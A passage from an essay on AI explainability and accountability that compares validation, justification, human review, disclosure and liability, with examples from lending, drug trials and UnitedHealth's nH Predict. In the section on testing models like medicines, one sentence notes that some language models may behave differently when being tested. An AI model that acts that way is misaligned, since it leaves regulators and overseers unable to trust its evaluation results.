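None of this carries over to large language models. A column headed "income" means the same thing for each applicant, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and no short table can translate a letter or write a program. Rudin's rule would permit such systems because no interpretable model performs as well. Even the sparse language models that Leo Gao and colleagues trained perform worse than ordinary ones. A bank could use a language model to read an applicant's documents and fill in the columns, then use a scoring table to make the decision. The applicant could then check the columns for mistakes, but nobody could explain why the language model misread a payslip.

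### Testing models as if they were medicines

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, gave the standard argument for relying on tests in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they trust these drugs because of their results. London thought medicine should treat AI the same way, limiting each system to the specific tasks for which careful testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

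Medicine also has good reasons to distrust explanations, and a regulator who accepts one in place of a trial can let more people die. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can precede sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

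Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, apply the same argument to AI policy in general. They classify systems by validity, meaning reliability and consistency, and by explainability. A system that is explainable but not yet valid should stay in supervised trials. One that is valid but opaque can be acceptable even in medicine or finance if independent bodies test it before and after release. Systems that are neither valid nor explainable may have to be banned. *Beyond Explainability* warns that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and would still require explanations where they are useful and not too expensive.

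The comparison with medicines is persuasive for a diagnostic tool, because somebody eventually finds out whether the patient was ill. It is less persuasive for lending, because a trial follows both the patients who took the drug and those who did not, while a lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, its decisions look 95% accurate. It made 70 mistakes if 40 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 330 if 300 would have, but its records are the same in both cases. The lender could estimate the number by approving some of the refused applicants at random, but this costs money and no law discussed here requires it.

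Even complete records can mislead. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals gave them intensive care straight away. A model that rates asthma patients as low-risk will score well when tested on those records, but if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could die. Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because their model was readable. A trial of the tool in actual use could also have revealed it, but only by putting those patients in danger. London's argument depends on such trials, which are more expensive, while firms that speak of validation often mean tests on existing records.

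Someone also has to choose what counts as a correct result. In a drug trial both sides agree that death is bad, but a model for handling requests for care can do very well by an insurer's standard and still deny patients the care they need. When UnitedHealthcare tested such a model, denials rose, and the minutes of a committee meeting described this increase as "validated", because reviewers were finding evidence against approval that earlier reviews had missed. CVS, another insurer, tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and decided that it threatened profits. In its documents, the company used the term "Mistake" approvals for those it thought it should have denied.

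Medicines are also more stable. A tablet made in autumn contains the same substance as one made in spring, but a supplier can replace a hosted AI model in between. Some language models may also behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a tablet does not change because it is in a trial. Tran, who also uses the comparison, notes that drug regulators built a system around their ignorance of causes, including phased approvals, disclosure duties, monitoring after release and compensation. A firm that relies on the comparison should accept those requirements too.

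### Whether people are any easier to explain

Bank managers are opaque as well. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) concluded that people risk applying a double standard if they demand an account of an algorithm's inner workings, and thought an algorithm's decisions should come with the kind of reasons we accept from each other.

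European law does apply a double standard to human and automated decisions. A bank manager who refuses a loan on a hunch, without using a computer, owes the applicant no explanation under either the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. American credit law treats both kinds of decision alike.

Some good reasons support holding a machine to a higher standard than a person. A prejudiced loan officer can mistreat hundreds of applicants, but a bank's network can make the same mistake about every applicant in the country, with no colleague who might decide differently. People can also question the officer and hold the officer to the answer. If the officer rejects one applicant for having too much debt and then approves another with more, the first has grounds for complaint, whereas an explanation generated for a network's decision doesn't constrain its later decisions.

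An algorithm is also easier to examine than a person. A tester can resubmit an application with only the sex changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer who remembers the first version. Algorithms can therefore meet a higher standard more easily, which partly justifies holding them to one. This supports requiring more tests of an algorithm than of a person, but not an account of every internal calculation, and Zerilli and colleagues seem to be right on that last point.

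### Explaining a mechanism and justifying a decision

Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to describe their mood while deciding a case, let alone which neurons fired. The judge instead gives the parties a justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument leading from them to the decision. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between how someone reaches a conclusion and what supports it. Górski thinks that technical explanations of AI describe how a system reached its decision, but someone refused a loan needs to know what supports that decision.

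An attribution can differ greatly from a justification. An attribution might show that being 55 contributed 40% towards an applicant's rejection. To justify the rejection, the bank would have to say why age is relevant to repaying this loan and which rule allows the bank to consider it. Górski models justification on a court that consults an expert. Under Polish law, the judge isn't bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a credit score should have to say why the score supports a refusal.

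Górski calls it "regulatory fiction" when a bank sends customers the output of SHAP instead, because the bank complies with a transparency rule on paper but tells the customer nothing usable. Górski bases this partly on earlier studies in which lawyers and tax specialists were shown the output of such methods as passages of text with the influential words highlighted. They were used to facts and chains of argument, and found these passages strange. The studies are weak evidence about borrowers, because the participants were professionals reading about law and tax, but borrowers are unlikely to find the output easier.

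Like Vredenburgh's demand for reasons, a duty to justify would expose the loan network's income penalty, but only if the lender had to justify the factors the network actually used. If the lender could choose its own argument, it could write a plausible letter about the dangers of debt and never mention income. Claude's account of carrying the one similarly justified the answer 95 without describing how Claude had computed it. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the results of explanation tools, with a layer of expert rules to limit invented facts. Such letters would be easier to read than a table of attributions, but they would repeat any errors in the attributions and make them more convincing.

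Judges' reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a judgment for bad reasoning, and the comparison with judges leaves this out. A refused borrower can ask the lender to review its own decision, but the lender may say no again. Unless someone independent can reject a poor justification, the charge of regulatory fiction would apply to justifications too.

### Six remedies compared

*Human review* has the same weakness if the reviewer answers to the firm. Clinical staff handled the cases where UnitedHealth used nH Predict, but a target of staying within 1% of its projections would have penalized them for disagreeing often. The Senate investigators worried that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to rubber-stamp a recommendation even where software can approve requests but not deny them. A regulator can check for such pressure by asking how often reviewers disagree with the software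 and what happens to those who do.

*Liability* can apply even if nobody understands the model. Under strict liability, which Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel favour, a firm pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to test thoroughly. The injured person still has to prove that the system caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes proof easier. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court must presume the point once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose only loss is a refused loan.

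The table compares these remedies with the others. It uses Burrell's three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and mismatch of scale.

| Remedy | Opacity it treats | Who bears the cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a decision | Secrecy about one case, and lack of expertise if the wording is plain; scale only by approximation | The deployer, and the applicant who has to act on it | Patterns across many decisions; whether the rule is a good one |
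| Simple model | Scale, and some lack of expertise | The developer, and people whom a less accurate model misjudges | Secrecy, wrong data, and tasks that need a language model |
| Validation | None directly; it replaces understanding with evidence of results | The developer or regulator, and people harmed by failures that the tests missed | Errors in single cases; the choice of what counts as success |
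| Disclosure | Secrecy | The firm, and the regulators and journalists who study the material | Scale, and anything the firm never recorded or understood |
| Human review | None directly; it can correct a decision that nobody can explain | The deployer, and the person who has to ask for it | Faults in the model; reviewers who defer to it |
| Liability | None directly; it gives firms a reason to find faults | The firm and its customers, and claimants until they win | Losses that are too small to sue over or that the law doesn't cover |

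A simpler model would have made little difference to patients assessed by nH Predict while staff had to keep to its projections. Explaining each projection might have helped a few more people to appeal. Disclosing denial rates by type of care would probably have cost the least, because UnitedHealth had the figures, and it would have given Medicare's regulator a reason to look at the staff targets. The families are relying on liability instead. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Four years after the injury, the court has not yet decided whether the company broke its contract.
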